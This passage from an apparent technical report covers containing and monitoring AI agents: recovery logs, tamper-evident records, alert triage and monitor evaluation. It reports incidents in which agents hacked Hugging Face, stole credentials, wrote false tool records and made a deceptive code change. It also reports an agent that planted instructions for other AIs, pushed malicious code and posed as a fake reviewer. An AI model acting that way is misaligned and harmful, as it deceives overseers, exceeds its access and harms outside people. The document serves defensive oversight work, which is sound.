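| Corrupted tools | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

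INFA-Guard did much better in its own developers' tests with the same model, where the share for corrupted tools fell to 2.1%. PropGuard's advantage is therefore uncertain, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model. The comparison between repairing and removing interactions is more informative. When the researchers replaced PropGuard's repairs with simply removing suspicious interactions, the group resisted corrupted tools in 86.7% of cases instead of 96.7%, probably because removal also cut off useful information.

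PropGuard gives an investigator a map of the harmful steps, a list of sources and, for each harmful step, a probable cause such as a message, tool or memory. It edits a copy of the interaction history, so the operator can keep the original. But re-running the agents' discussion does not recall an email an agent has already sent.

### LogAct: resuming from a stopped agent's log

Restarting an agent requires a reliable record of what the old agent had finished. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write each intended action to a log before carrying it out. Separate programs called voters check the intention, another program records approval or refusal, and the action runs only after approval is recorded. The result is logged as a separate entry. If a crash leaves an approved intention without a result, the action may have happened fully, partly or not at all.

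The researchers demonstrated recovery on a task that required a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for each of 2,000 folders. They ran the task repeatedly until one run exceeded three minutes, then stopped that agent after it had completed 1,184 folders. A new agent received the old agent's logged intentions and checked the output file to see how much was done. It found 816 folders left and identified the slow part of the code. After this inspection, which took 31 seconds, it finished the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds with a faster method.

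This was a single demonstration, on a task where repeating a step would do no harm. Repeating a payment would do harm, so LogAct aims to run each action at most once and has the new agent inspect its environment before it retries anything. In case the old agent returns, the new controlling program records its takeover in the log, and the other programs ignore any intention that the old program adds afterwards.

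The log records the complete recovery in 29 time-ordered entries, so supervisors can see a fault that automatic recovery can otherwise hide. The stopped agent was only slow, but if an attacker's instructions had misled it, those instructions might also appear in its log, and a replacement that read them could go wrong in the same way. A person or a separate filter should probably check the log before a new agent uses it.

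### When the isolated agent was healthy

Yan and colleagues describe a case in which a detector ranked the wrong agents highest. Eight agents discussed an accounting question after an attacker had poisoned the memories of three. PropGuard's scoring model gave its highest scores, between 0.989 and 0.998, to three agents with clean memories, two of which were still answering correctly. The poisoned agents scored between 0.817 and 0.839, so an operator who isolated the three top scorers would have left all three poisoned agents running. PropGuard's later search found the poisoned agents, but it also treated one clean agent as a source of the attack and regenerated its answer.

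Even an accurate detector can isolate mostly healthy agents when few agents are compromised. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and two are compromised. A detector that catches both but wrongly flags 2% of the others will isolate about 22 agents, 20 of them healthy. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but the browser agent completed only eight of its tasks. Zero false alarms in 50 tasks is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

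A healthy agent can also lose access because it shares work with a suspect one. Zhu and Wang consider a worker that serves two jobs under separate authority. Shutting it down for one job would interrupt the other, so their protocol removes only the authority that came from the suspect job. This depends on good records of who authorised what. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that without such records, a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

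To correct the detector, its developers need the exact input it received, its version and score, and the later finding that the agent was healthy. They can then run a revised detector on the saved inputs to check whether it avoids the mistake and still catches real incidents. A release entry containing only "access restored" does not show whether the agent was repaired or never needed repair. Developers should also examine some agents that the detector did not flag, because the isolation records do not include the incidents it missed.

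In LogAct's tests on a benchmark of attacks hidden in an agent's data, a voter with fixed rules cut the attacks' success rate from 48.2% to 1.4%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the first, raised completion to 78.4% with no increase in successful attacks. The researchers derived the fixed rules from earlier runs on the same benchmark, so the rules would probably block fewer unfamiliar attacks. The log records each vote separately, so a reviewer can see which voter refused a legitimate action.

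AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return. This reduces the risk of releasing a compromised agent too soon, but it also keeps a wrongly isolated agent out of service longer.

### Drills and deliberate faults

An operator can deliberately isolate an agent to check whether the isolation leaves a usable record. AWS recommends testing isolation, fallbacks and evidence capture every quarter. Fault injection, introducing a controlled fault and observing its effects, allows more frequent tests. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, timing-dependent or unsafe to study by waiting for them in a live system.

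*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents and make tools or models return errors. It runs a task normally, repeats it with the fault and records both runs in the same trace format. The researchers tested one-second delays on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times per condition. In a simple system with a planner and a coder, delaying the message between them added an average of 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system with agents for design, coding and testing, a delayed message added 59 seconds on average but only 6.6 at the median. A few very slow runs evidently raised the average, and some of that slowness may be ordinary variation between runs.

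The tool's current faults do not include a revoked credential or an isolated agent, although developers can add new ones. It also marks each fault in the trace, which helps with debugging but would reveal the fault to investigators in a drill. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a better method for drills, in which the program that injects the faults records them separately. Investigators can then work from the ordinary logs and compare their conclusions with that record.

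For the invoicing system, a drill could plant a fake database password, let the coding agent start a helper and then isolate the agent. Reviewers who had not seen the drill would have to establish which records the agent read, which other agents had opened its files and when the helper stopped. They should also have to cite the log entries supporting each answer. *SSCBench* (2026) explains that two runs can have the same fault and outcome but differ in the information available, so a correct conclusion could be a lucky guess.

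A harder drill would stop the harness after an action has taken effect but before it logs the result. The reviewers should then check the outside system, for example by counting the payments that arrived. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) uses this kind of check in its fault tests, and cautions that killing a process is not the same as a power cut or hardware failure. The recovery procedure needs testing too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence from cloud incidents that recovery actions can cause severe failures, and recommends treating recovery code as carefully as any other production code. Some drills should isolate a healthy agent without telling the reviewers, to test whether the record lets them recognise the mistake.

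## Protecting records from alteration, and what it costs

A drill can show whether reviewers understand a record, but in a real incident they also need to know whether anyone has changed it. How far they can trust it depends first on who wrote it. If the coding agent writes in its own log that it read no customer data, the claim comes from the agent under investigation. A database log showing that agent 412 read three records is stronger evidence, as long as the agent cannot write to that log.

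*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assumes that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In its design, the harness writes each record to a store the agent cannot modify. The design does not cover a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store, so those cases need further protection.

### Keeping the log out of reach

The simplest protection is to give the harness a credential that lets it add records to the log but not change or delete them, and to give the agent no credential for the log. The harness's credential also has to be kept out of any place the agent might search, unlike the monitoring credentials that OpenAI's agents found in July.

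Append-only storage accepts new records and refuses changes to old ones. When software enforces the rule, an administrator can often switch it off. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), pointed out that cryptography cannot prevent someone from deleting records. It can only ensure that the deletion is noticed. Preventing deletion takes a physical medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

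Human administrators' access should be limited too. Separation of duties gives control of the agents and control of the log store to different people, so the people who run the agents cannot delete the agents' logs. In the invoicing example, R. Lind isolated the coding agent and later approved its release. If Lind could also edit the log, it would not be an independent record of those decisions.

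### Hash chains

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different record with the same one. A hash chain links records by including each record's predecessor in the calculation:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record. For the first record, hᵢ₋₁ is a fixed starting value, such as a string of zeros. Suppose someone changes the second of these three records to "Agent 412 reads no customer records". The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

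| Record | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, network filter refuses a connection by agent 412 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:06, agent 412 reads three customer records | b940 | 51aa |
| 3 | 14:23, R. Lind isolates agent 412 | 2fd8 | e06b |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that record 2 no longer matches its stored hash. Replacing b940 with 51aa doesn't hide the change, because the hash of record 3 depends on the hash of record 2. Whoever made the change would have to replace every later hash as well.

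Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute the hashes, because the hash function is public. The new chain will be as consistent as the old one. A chain also doesn't reveal whether records were deleted from its end. If someone deletes record 3, the last in the log, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the log contains no sign that an isolation took place.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured both weaknesses in logs of 10,000 artificial agent events. The chain detected an edited or deleted record at nine of the ten positions they tested. It missed changes to the final record because no later record links back to it. They also made alternative versions of the log that shared its beginning and then diverged. The chain alone detected none of these because each version was internally consistent.

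Schneier and Kelsey's method makes the log harder to rewrite by adding a secret key. The logging machine uses the key to compute a code for each record, then replaces the key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at record 500 gets the current key but cannot work backwards to the earlier ones, so they cannot forge the first 499 records. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the original key and can recalculate all the codes. It will also detect deleted records the next time the two machines communicate.

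Nothing protects the records a machine writes after an intruder takes it over, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Schneier and Kelsey therefore treated the time between contacts with the trusted machine as adjustable. A company that expects more frequent break-ins should have its machines send their records elsewhere more often.

### Checkpoints held by someone else

A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's length and latest hash at a given time. In the example, it might record that at 14:25 the log had three records and its latest hash was 2fd8. The company sends it to an outside party, called a witness, which keeps a copy that the company can't change. If someone later deletes record 3, the log will be shorter than the length recorded in the checkpoint. If someone rewrites the whole chain, the third hash will no longer match. The signature prevents the company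 from denying that it issued the checkpoint.

Records written since the last checkpoint can still be altered without detection. If an agent produces one record a second and the log issues a checkpoint every 100 records, someone has up to 100 seconds to alter a record. An operator could also delay a checkpoint on purpose. The witness should therefore expect checkpoints on a schedule and treat a late one as a warning.

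A dishonest operator could send different versions of the log to different witnesses. In Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), whoever submits a record receives a signed commitment to the log's contents and immediately passes it to auditors. The auditors compare the commitments they receive and demand proof that the versions agree. Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is tamper-evident only if someone audits it. Storing checkpoints therefore gives a company very little protection if it never compares them with the log.

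The choice of witness depends on who might dispute the records. For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient. Two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service can use it as the witness. When the parties have no third party they all trust, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend publishing checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers. They did not test their system against the cheaper alternatives, so their case for a blockchain rests on an argument about trust rather than on measurements.

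Agents in the same system can also keep partial evidence of one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that two machines exchange the latest hashes of their logs and that each record the other's hash in its own log. When the planner delegates work to the coding agent, their harnesses could do the same. Anyone trying to alter the coding agent's log undetected would then have to alter the planner's too, along with the log of every other agent that had exchanged hashes with either. The exchange offers less protection when one administrator controls all the logs.

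### Merkle trees: one record among a million

To check one old record against a checkpoint in a hash chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from that record up to the checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. The checkpoint contains the signed root.

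Suppose a log has eight records and the company wants to prove that record 3 is one of them. It gives the auditor record 3 and three hashes:

1. The hash of record 4. The auditor combines it with the hash of record 3 to get the hash for records 3 and 4.
2. The combined hash of records 1 and 2. Adding it gives the hash for records 1 to 4.
3. The combined hash of records 5 to 8. Adding it gives the root.

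If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, record 3 was in the log when the company signed the checkpoint. The auditor has not seen any of the other seven records.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. A log of eight records (2³) needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) needs 20, which take 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving that a particular event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB with a hash chain, while their tree needed 3 KB.

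An auditor can also use the tree to verify that an old log is the beginning of a newer one. With last week's root and today's, the auditor asks for the hashes that connect them and recalculates both roots. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that an operator who once shows a reader a false version has to keep extending that version for the same reader indefinitely, and that the deception fails as soon as that reader compares roots with someone else.

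Certificate Transparency has made this method routine on the web. Certificates confirm the identity of websites, and public logs record them so that anyone can look for certificates issued wrongly. A browser or website can request proof that a log contains a certificate its operator promised to include. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the organisation that sets internet standards, failure to provide the proof is evidence that the log is not working correctly. The final version, IETF's *RFC 9162*, is an experimental specification, not a formal internet standard. No comparable public log exists for AI agents, although Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest creating one.

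### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of an agent's records on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries undetected |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | A third party can check entries or batches without relying on the original system |

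The researchers found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they compared with their own framework, so most existing work would probably score 0 or 1.

The scale is useful for quick comparison, but it doesn't account for who controls the log. If the operator holds the signing key, it can rewrite a level 3 log and sign the new version. A level 1 log on another company's servers may be harder to alter. An operator reporting its level should also say who holds the key and whether anyone outside the organization keeps checkpoints.

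Nian and colleagues explain that signing a log after an incident only helps detect changes made after the signing, and someone may already have altered the record by then. For example, if OpenAI had signed its copy of the message board on 20 July, the signature could not have shown that agents had not altered the board the day before.

### Unaltered records can still be false or incomplete

All of these methods show that a record has not changed since the log accepted it, but not that the record was true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious participant could insert garbage, which the log would then preserve. It would also preserve false tool records like those that investigators from METR (2026) and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's transcripts.

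They also cannot reveal an event that never reached the log, although a missing checkpoint would expose the loss of a whole batch of records. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest, but have not built, a recorder running on hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator had not replaced the recorder, although the hardware could itself have flaws.

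The practical remedy is to compare logs from independent sources. A network log lists connections, and an identity log lists logins, new accounts and uses of credentials, regardless of what the agent reports about itself. The comparison has to look both for events missing from the harness log and for events that appear only there, because the two mean different things.

| Event | Harness log | Independent log | Likely explanation |
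|---|---|---|---|
| Request to the package store | Present | Present in the network log | The agent made the request |
| Login to the customer database | Missing | Present in the identity log | The agent used a route the harness does not record, or the harness lost the entry |
| "All tests passed" | Present | The operating system's log shows no test program running | The report is false, or the tests ran on another machine |

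OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from activity of this kind. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the alert concerned unusual "identity-related" calls, which are software requests involving accounts or credentials. Responders could see that something was wrong without reading the agents' transcripts.

Two logs are independent only if the same fault or intruder could not easily corrupt both. If the harness writes both logs, or one administrator can edit both, their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. Comparing logs produces false alarms when clocks are out of sync or several agents share an account, so the comparison depends on the identifiers and counters used to join traces. Issuing checkpoints for each log before the comparison helps, because nobody can then alter one log to match the other unnoticed.

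### What the protection costs in time

Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before they run, while keeping tamper-evident records, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured this delay in *AEGIS*, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. AEGIS scans each call for signs of an attack, checks it against the company's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Yuan and Zhao worked on both papers, so the first does not independently confirm the second.

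The test covered 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation. The slowest 5% took at least 14.7 milliseconds and the slowest 1% at least 23.1. These times cover interception, the exchange with the checking service, the scan and the rule check. A model commonly takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so 8.3 milliseconds adds less than 1%. A checking service in a distant data centre would take longer to reach.

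Waiting for human review can take far longer. When AEGIS holds a call for review, the agent stops completely for up to five minutes. AEGIS also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of which were database queries containing the word OR. At that rate, a run with 1,000 tool calls would have about 12 false alarms. Most of the overhead comes from checking actions, which a company can skip if it only wants tamper-evident logs.

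Hash-chained logging alone adds much less overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event for their full system. Their measurements show that the 48 microseconds is the total time, although they describe it as added time. Plain logging of the same events took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The more detailed record format used most of the extra space, and the hashes used little.

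The median does not reflect occasional pauses. The system builds a tree and prepares a checkpoint after every 100 events, and the slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds. An operator can run this work in the background. Other measurements suggest that the usual logging time could fall further. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds per hash-chained record with the checks in the core of the operating system. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recording a state transfer took between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds. Recording the eighth, the shortening of an agent's context, took 81.6 microseconds because the harness also had to compare the text before and after.

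### A million runs a day

Suppose a company runs agents a million times a day and each run produces 1,000 events. That makes a billion events a day, or about 11,600 a second.

| | Per event | Per run | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, plain log | 272 bytes | 0.27 MB | 0.27 TB |
| Storage, protected log | 512 bytes | 0.51 MB | 0.51 TB |
| Processing time, protected log | 48 microseconds | 0.048 seconds | 13.3 hours |

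Processing would use about half of one processor core, although a real system would need spare capacity for busy periods. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 10,500 events a second on one core when other machines made the signatures. Storage comes to about 187 TB a year, which a company of this size can afford. Protection and the fuller record format account for about 88 TB of that.

Publishing checkpoints can cost more if the company publishes too many. On a low-cost blockchain network, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events with a checkpoint every 100 events. At that rate, a billion events a day would cost about $23,000 a day. The fee depends only on the number of checkpoints, so the company could combine the roots from all its runs into one larger tree and publish a single root every minute. At the same price per checkpoint, that would cost about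 $3.30 a day. Each root would cover roughly 700,000 events, and proving that an event belonged to the log would still take only about 20 hashes. These estimates assume particular network fees, which fluctuate.

Storing the content that the records refer to costs far more than anything else. The 0.5 TB a day covers only compact records of hashes and identifiers, with prompts, files and tool results stored elsewhere. For agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that full screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers. A million such runs a day would produce hundreds of terabytes daily, possibly petabytes.

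The company could keep only a 32-byte hash of each screenshot, which also helps to prove later what someone redacted. But nobody can reconstruct a screenshot from its hash, so if the company deletes the original, an auditor can confirm that a screenshot existed at the time but cannot find out what the agent saw.

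## How an alert reaches a person who can act

To stop an agent, someone has to learn about the event in time, understand it and have the power to act, even when the record is complete and well protected. An alert usually passes through seven steps, and it can fail at any of them.

| Step | What happens | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A detector rates how worrying a run or an action is | No detector is running on that system, or the threshold is too high |
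| Grouping | Software joins alerts that share a cause | A real alert disappears into a harmless group |
| Triage | A person or a model ranks the groups by urgency | An attack gets the label of an ordinary error |
| Notification | A message or page goes to a responder | Nobody is on duty, or the message goes to someone without authority |
| Human judgement | The responder decides whether the alert is real and serious | The responder explains it away, or trusts a wrong label |
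| Action | The responder pauses, isolates or ends the run | The responder lacks the tool to stop it, or stops only part of it |
| Confirmation | Someone checks from outside that the activity has ended | A helper or a second copy keeps running |

OpenAI's safeguards failed at different steps in June and July. The 27 June alert reached responders, but they let the run continue. In July, no detector was scoring the agents' reasoning text.

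### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a day, and in 10 of those runs an agent does something serious enough that a person should stop it. A detector catches 95% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 = 8.7%

The staff receive about 109 alerts a day, of which fewer than 10 are real. At ten minutes each, checking them all takes about 18 hours. The detector also misses one serious run every two days on average.

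A more sensitive detector would barely help, because almost all runs are harmless and most alerts come from them. If it caught 99% of serious runs, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 9%. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% of harmless runs would instead raise that share to 49%.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) trained small neural networks on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application studied. The networks learn to compress and rebuild a run's features, such as its duration, the number of tokens used and the meaning of the agents' text. If a network rebuilds a run badly, the system flags the run as unusual and raises an alert. The check took about 0.06 seconds, compared with more than eight for the fastest detectors based on a language model.

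Averaged over five types of failure, the combined detector caught 77% of the faulty runs and flagged 27% of the normal ones. About 75% of its alerts were correct, but half the test runs were faulty. In the company above, the same detector would raise about eight real alerts and 2,667 false ones a day, or roughly one real alert in 350. This comparison is a little unfair to the detector, because the researchers set its alert threshold on data that was also half faulty. A company with rare incidents would choose a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

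The detector's accuracy also varied widely by type of attack, which the averages don't show. It caught 94% of malicious instructions hidden in web pages, with 6% false flags, but it was right less than half the time on poisoned memory.

### Grouping alerts and checking them twice

Grouping alerts by cause reduces the number of items a person has to read. Suppose that 80 of the 100 false alerts come from one misconfigured package store, which makes agents repeat blocked requests, and that the real alerts come from three incidents. The day's 109 alerts then become about 24 items, three of which are real. The staff can now check everything in four hours, although the detector is no more accurate.

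Grouping can hide a serious alert among harmless ones that look like it. In the invoicing example, the coding agent's refused request to a public website would fall into the package-store group, and a responder might close all 81 alerts together. The software should therefore split off any agent that later behaves differently from the rest of the group, for instance by logging in to a customer database.

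Grouping can also reveal an incident that is hard to see one run at a time. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations that began on 8 July, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. Serious runs were not rare that week, so if the total was 30,000 agents, about 80% of the alerts from the hypothetical detector above would have been real (1,140 real and 288 false). Grouping those alerts by the shared package store would have shown hundreds of supposedly separate agents working together.

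A second check can also reduce false alerts. In LumiMAS, a language model reads each flagged log and can label it harmless, which cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average. The effect on the company's 10,000 daily runs depends on how many real alerts the check also dismisses.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Serious runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 0.5 |
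| Second check dismisses 60% of false alerts and no real ones | 9.5 | 40 | 19% | 0.5 |
| Second check dismisses 60% of false alerts and 10% of real ones | 8.55 | 40 | 18% | 1.45 |

The less careful check cuts the staff's reading by more than half, but they miss nearly three times as many serious runs. The extra misses are harder to notice than the reduced reading, so a company should test the second check on known incidents as well as on false alarms.

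Using two checks can also reduce the computation that monitoring requires. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for its misuse filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. The light check has to err toward flagging too much, because traffic it doesn't flag never reaches the heavier check.

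Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than an agent that summarises meeting notes. They cite network security, where companies learned to log only a sample of their traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for measuring volume but is badly suited to finding rare events. If the company examined one run in 1,000, it would find a serious incident about every 100 days.

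### Alert fatigue and misplaced trust

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after many false ones. It develops when most alerts are false, because dismissing them is usually correct. A responder who dismissed all 109 alerts without reading them would be right 91% of the time.

Most of the evidence from practice comes from conventional security teams. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of analysts experience burnout. The burnout figure is second-hand, and it does not show that alerts caused the burnout or that burned-out analysts miss more incidents. Agents may make the work harder because reviewers need subject knowledge as well as skill at sorting alerts. A reviewer at a bank, for example, has to decide whether an agent's treatment of a client was defensible or discriminatory.

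People can also trust an automated judgement too much, which psychologists call automation bias, so a wrong label is dangerous even when the alert is correct. The language model in LumiMAS tended to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations, which are a model's unintended false statements. Solomon and colleagues think this happened because both make an agent's output drift from its input. A responder who accepted the label would probably report a bug and leave the attacked agent running.

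A company can measure both problems by mixing test alerts with known answers into the ordinary queue. Some should be real incidents with a reassuring label, and others should be harmless runs with an alarming one. The share that responders get right would be a better measure of the monitoring than the number of alerts they close.

### What a supervisor should see

A responder who has only a few minutes needs a current map of the agents, a short account of the event and direct access to the raw record. For the invoicing incident, the screen at 14:30 might contain the following.

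| Part of the display | Content at 14:30 |
|---|---|
| Map | Planner 409 paused. Coding agent 412 isolated, confirmed 14:24. Helper 415 **still running**. Testing agent 411 running; has read a file from 412. Map updated 4 seconds ago |
| Account | Agent 412 read three customer records at 14:06 with an old password. It started helper 415, which may have the same password. Not yet known: whether 415 has used it |
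| Raw record | Links from each statement to the database log, the network filter's log and the transcripts |

Like the isolation record, the map has to distinguish ordered isolations from confirmed ones. It also has to show when it was last updated, since a frozen screen looks the same as a quiet system. The account should include what is still unknown, because the responder often has to find that out next.

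In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a display built on a similar principle. They first interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. All eight found it mentally demanding to piece together an overview from raw logs, and some took notes to reconstruct the agents' plans. The resulting tool has three layers. The top layer summarises the overall plans and their progress, the middle layer covers the actions within each plan, and the bottom layer contains the log entries. Clicking a summary leads to the entries beneath it.

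Twelve developers then diagnosed two failed runs each, one with DiLLS and one with a plain chronological log. They had 20 minutes per run. In these runs, Magentic-One, the system with an orchestrator and specialist agents, had answered ordinary research questions wrongly.

| Measure | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
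| Share of failures that all three people examining a run reported | 20% | 58% |

The differences in failures and confidence were statistically significant, and participants also found the work less demanding. DiLLS helped most with faults that take an overview to find, such as a bad plan or a step the agents skipped.

The study had no answer key, so it cannot show whether the extra failures were real or the extra confidence was justified. The higher agreement is also inconclusive, since three people may agree because they all found the true fault or because they all read the same summary. Sheng and colleagues asked participants to support each finding with evidence from the run, which makes wholly invented findings less likely. The participants were also developers studying a finished run, not operators deciding whether to stop a live one.

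LumiMAS has had no comparable test with supervisors. Its explanations averaged 7.5 out of 10 on an automated score, and experts who reviewed a sample found that the explanations fitted the failures and helped to interpret them. But the experts received the correct answer with each case, so their ratings don't show whether an explanation would help someone who has yet to find the fault.

### When an AI writes the account

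Both tools use language models to write their explanations, which may be the only practical way to cover thousands of long transcripts. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries can contain errors, and one of their participants showed why access to the raw record is useful. The agents had judged that a revised plan was making progress, but she could see little difference from the previous attempt. She opened the details and found that the agents had apparently ignored some of what they had already learned. If she had read only the summary, she might have accepted their assessment.

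Summaries can mislead by adopting the agent's view of its own conduct, as the analysts at OpenAI did when they played down a deceptive code change. An agent may also write text to influence an AI reader. During tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. A model that summarises such an agent's transcript reads the same kind of text, so it should have no tools and no power to close an alert.

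Software can copy times, identifiers, permissions and isolation status directly from the log, so a model can't get them wrong. The model can write only the explanation that connects them, with a link to the log entry behind each statement. A person should still read the full record of some randomly chosen runs.

### Who may stop a run, and what if nobody answers?

The responder on duty needs the authority to pause a run and a tool to do it. An alert is of little use if the person who receives it has to find a manager before acting. Restarting the run can require a second person's approval, as AWS recommends.

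After the July incident, OpenAI published new rules for alerts from its monitoring of reasoning text:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces.
2. The most severe alerts, such as the crossing of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The responders may end the experiment.
3. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

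Under the third rule, responders pause a run when they are unsure that it is safe. On 27 June, they could let the run continue without proving that it was safe. The published wording leaves open whether an alert counts as false when it accurately reports an attack that the evaluation instructed agents to carry out. If responders may count such an alert as false because the behaviour was expected, they could repeat the decision of 27 June.

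As of 26 August, OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff did not respond within a short period. Until this exists, an unanswered page leaves the agents running. A simple version would page a second person after five minutes without a response and pause the run after ten. OpenAI was also working out who decides on pausing, isolation, notifying outsiders and approving a restart.

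The two 30-minute periods could add up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. If the rule had covered the 19 July alert, a pause within an hour would have been early enough to matter, because agents did not read the stored secrets until more than two and a half hours after the alert. An hour would have been too slow on 11 July, when the whole sequence took 29 minutes. An agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, a Hugging Face machine disclosed secrets at 04:38, and the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board by 05:04.

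### Would OpenAI's monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI's technical report and its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both claim that the current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. Readers can use the dates in the technical report to check whether there was enough to detect by then.

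| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet | 77 |
| 8 July, 16:01 | First post on the new message board | 61 |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in the Modal customer's sandbox | 44 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 19 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face machine discloses secrets | 0 |

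At least three serious events occurred more than a day before the breach, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A monitor needed to catch only one of the many agents involved, so the claim is plausible.

This estimate was made in hindsight, though, and outside investigators have not confirmed it. OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so the same incident is probably an easier test than a new one would be. Neither account gives a rate of false pages. The rate matters because a monitor that flagged every agent in a hacking test would also have caught these agents, but staff would soon have stopped taking its alerts seriously.

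A page might not have led to a pause either, since responders had seen the earlier message board in June and let the run continue. The blog post concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is slightly stronger than the technical report's "could have".

A fairer test would freeze the monitor and run it on an incident its developers had not studied, mixed with many ordinary runs. It would measure false pages as well as detections.

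The simplest change, and possibly the most useful, is that OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

### An incident contained within an hour

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve simulated hacking challenges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

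In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline of the 34.5-hour run. When someone publicly warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The maintainer did not accept the code.

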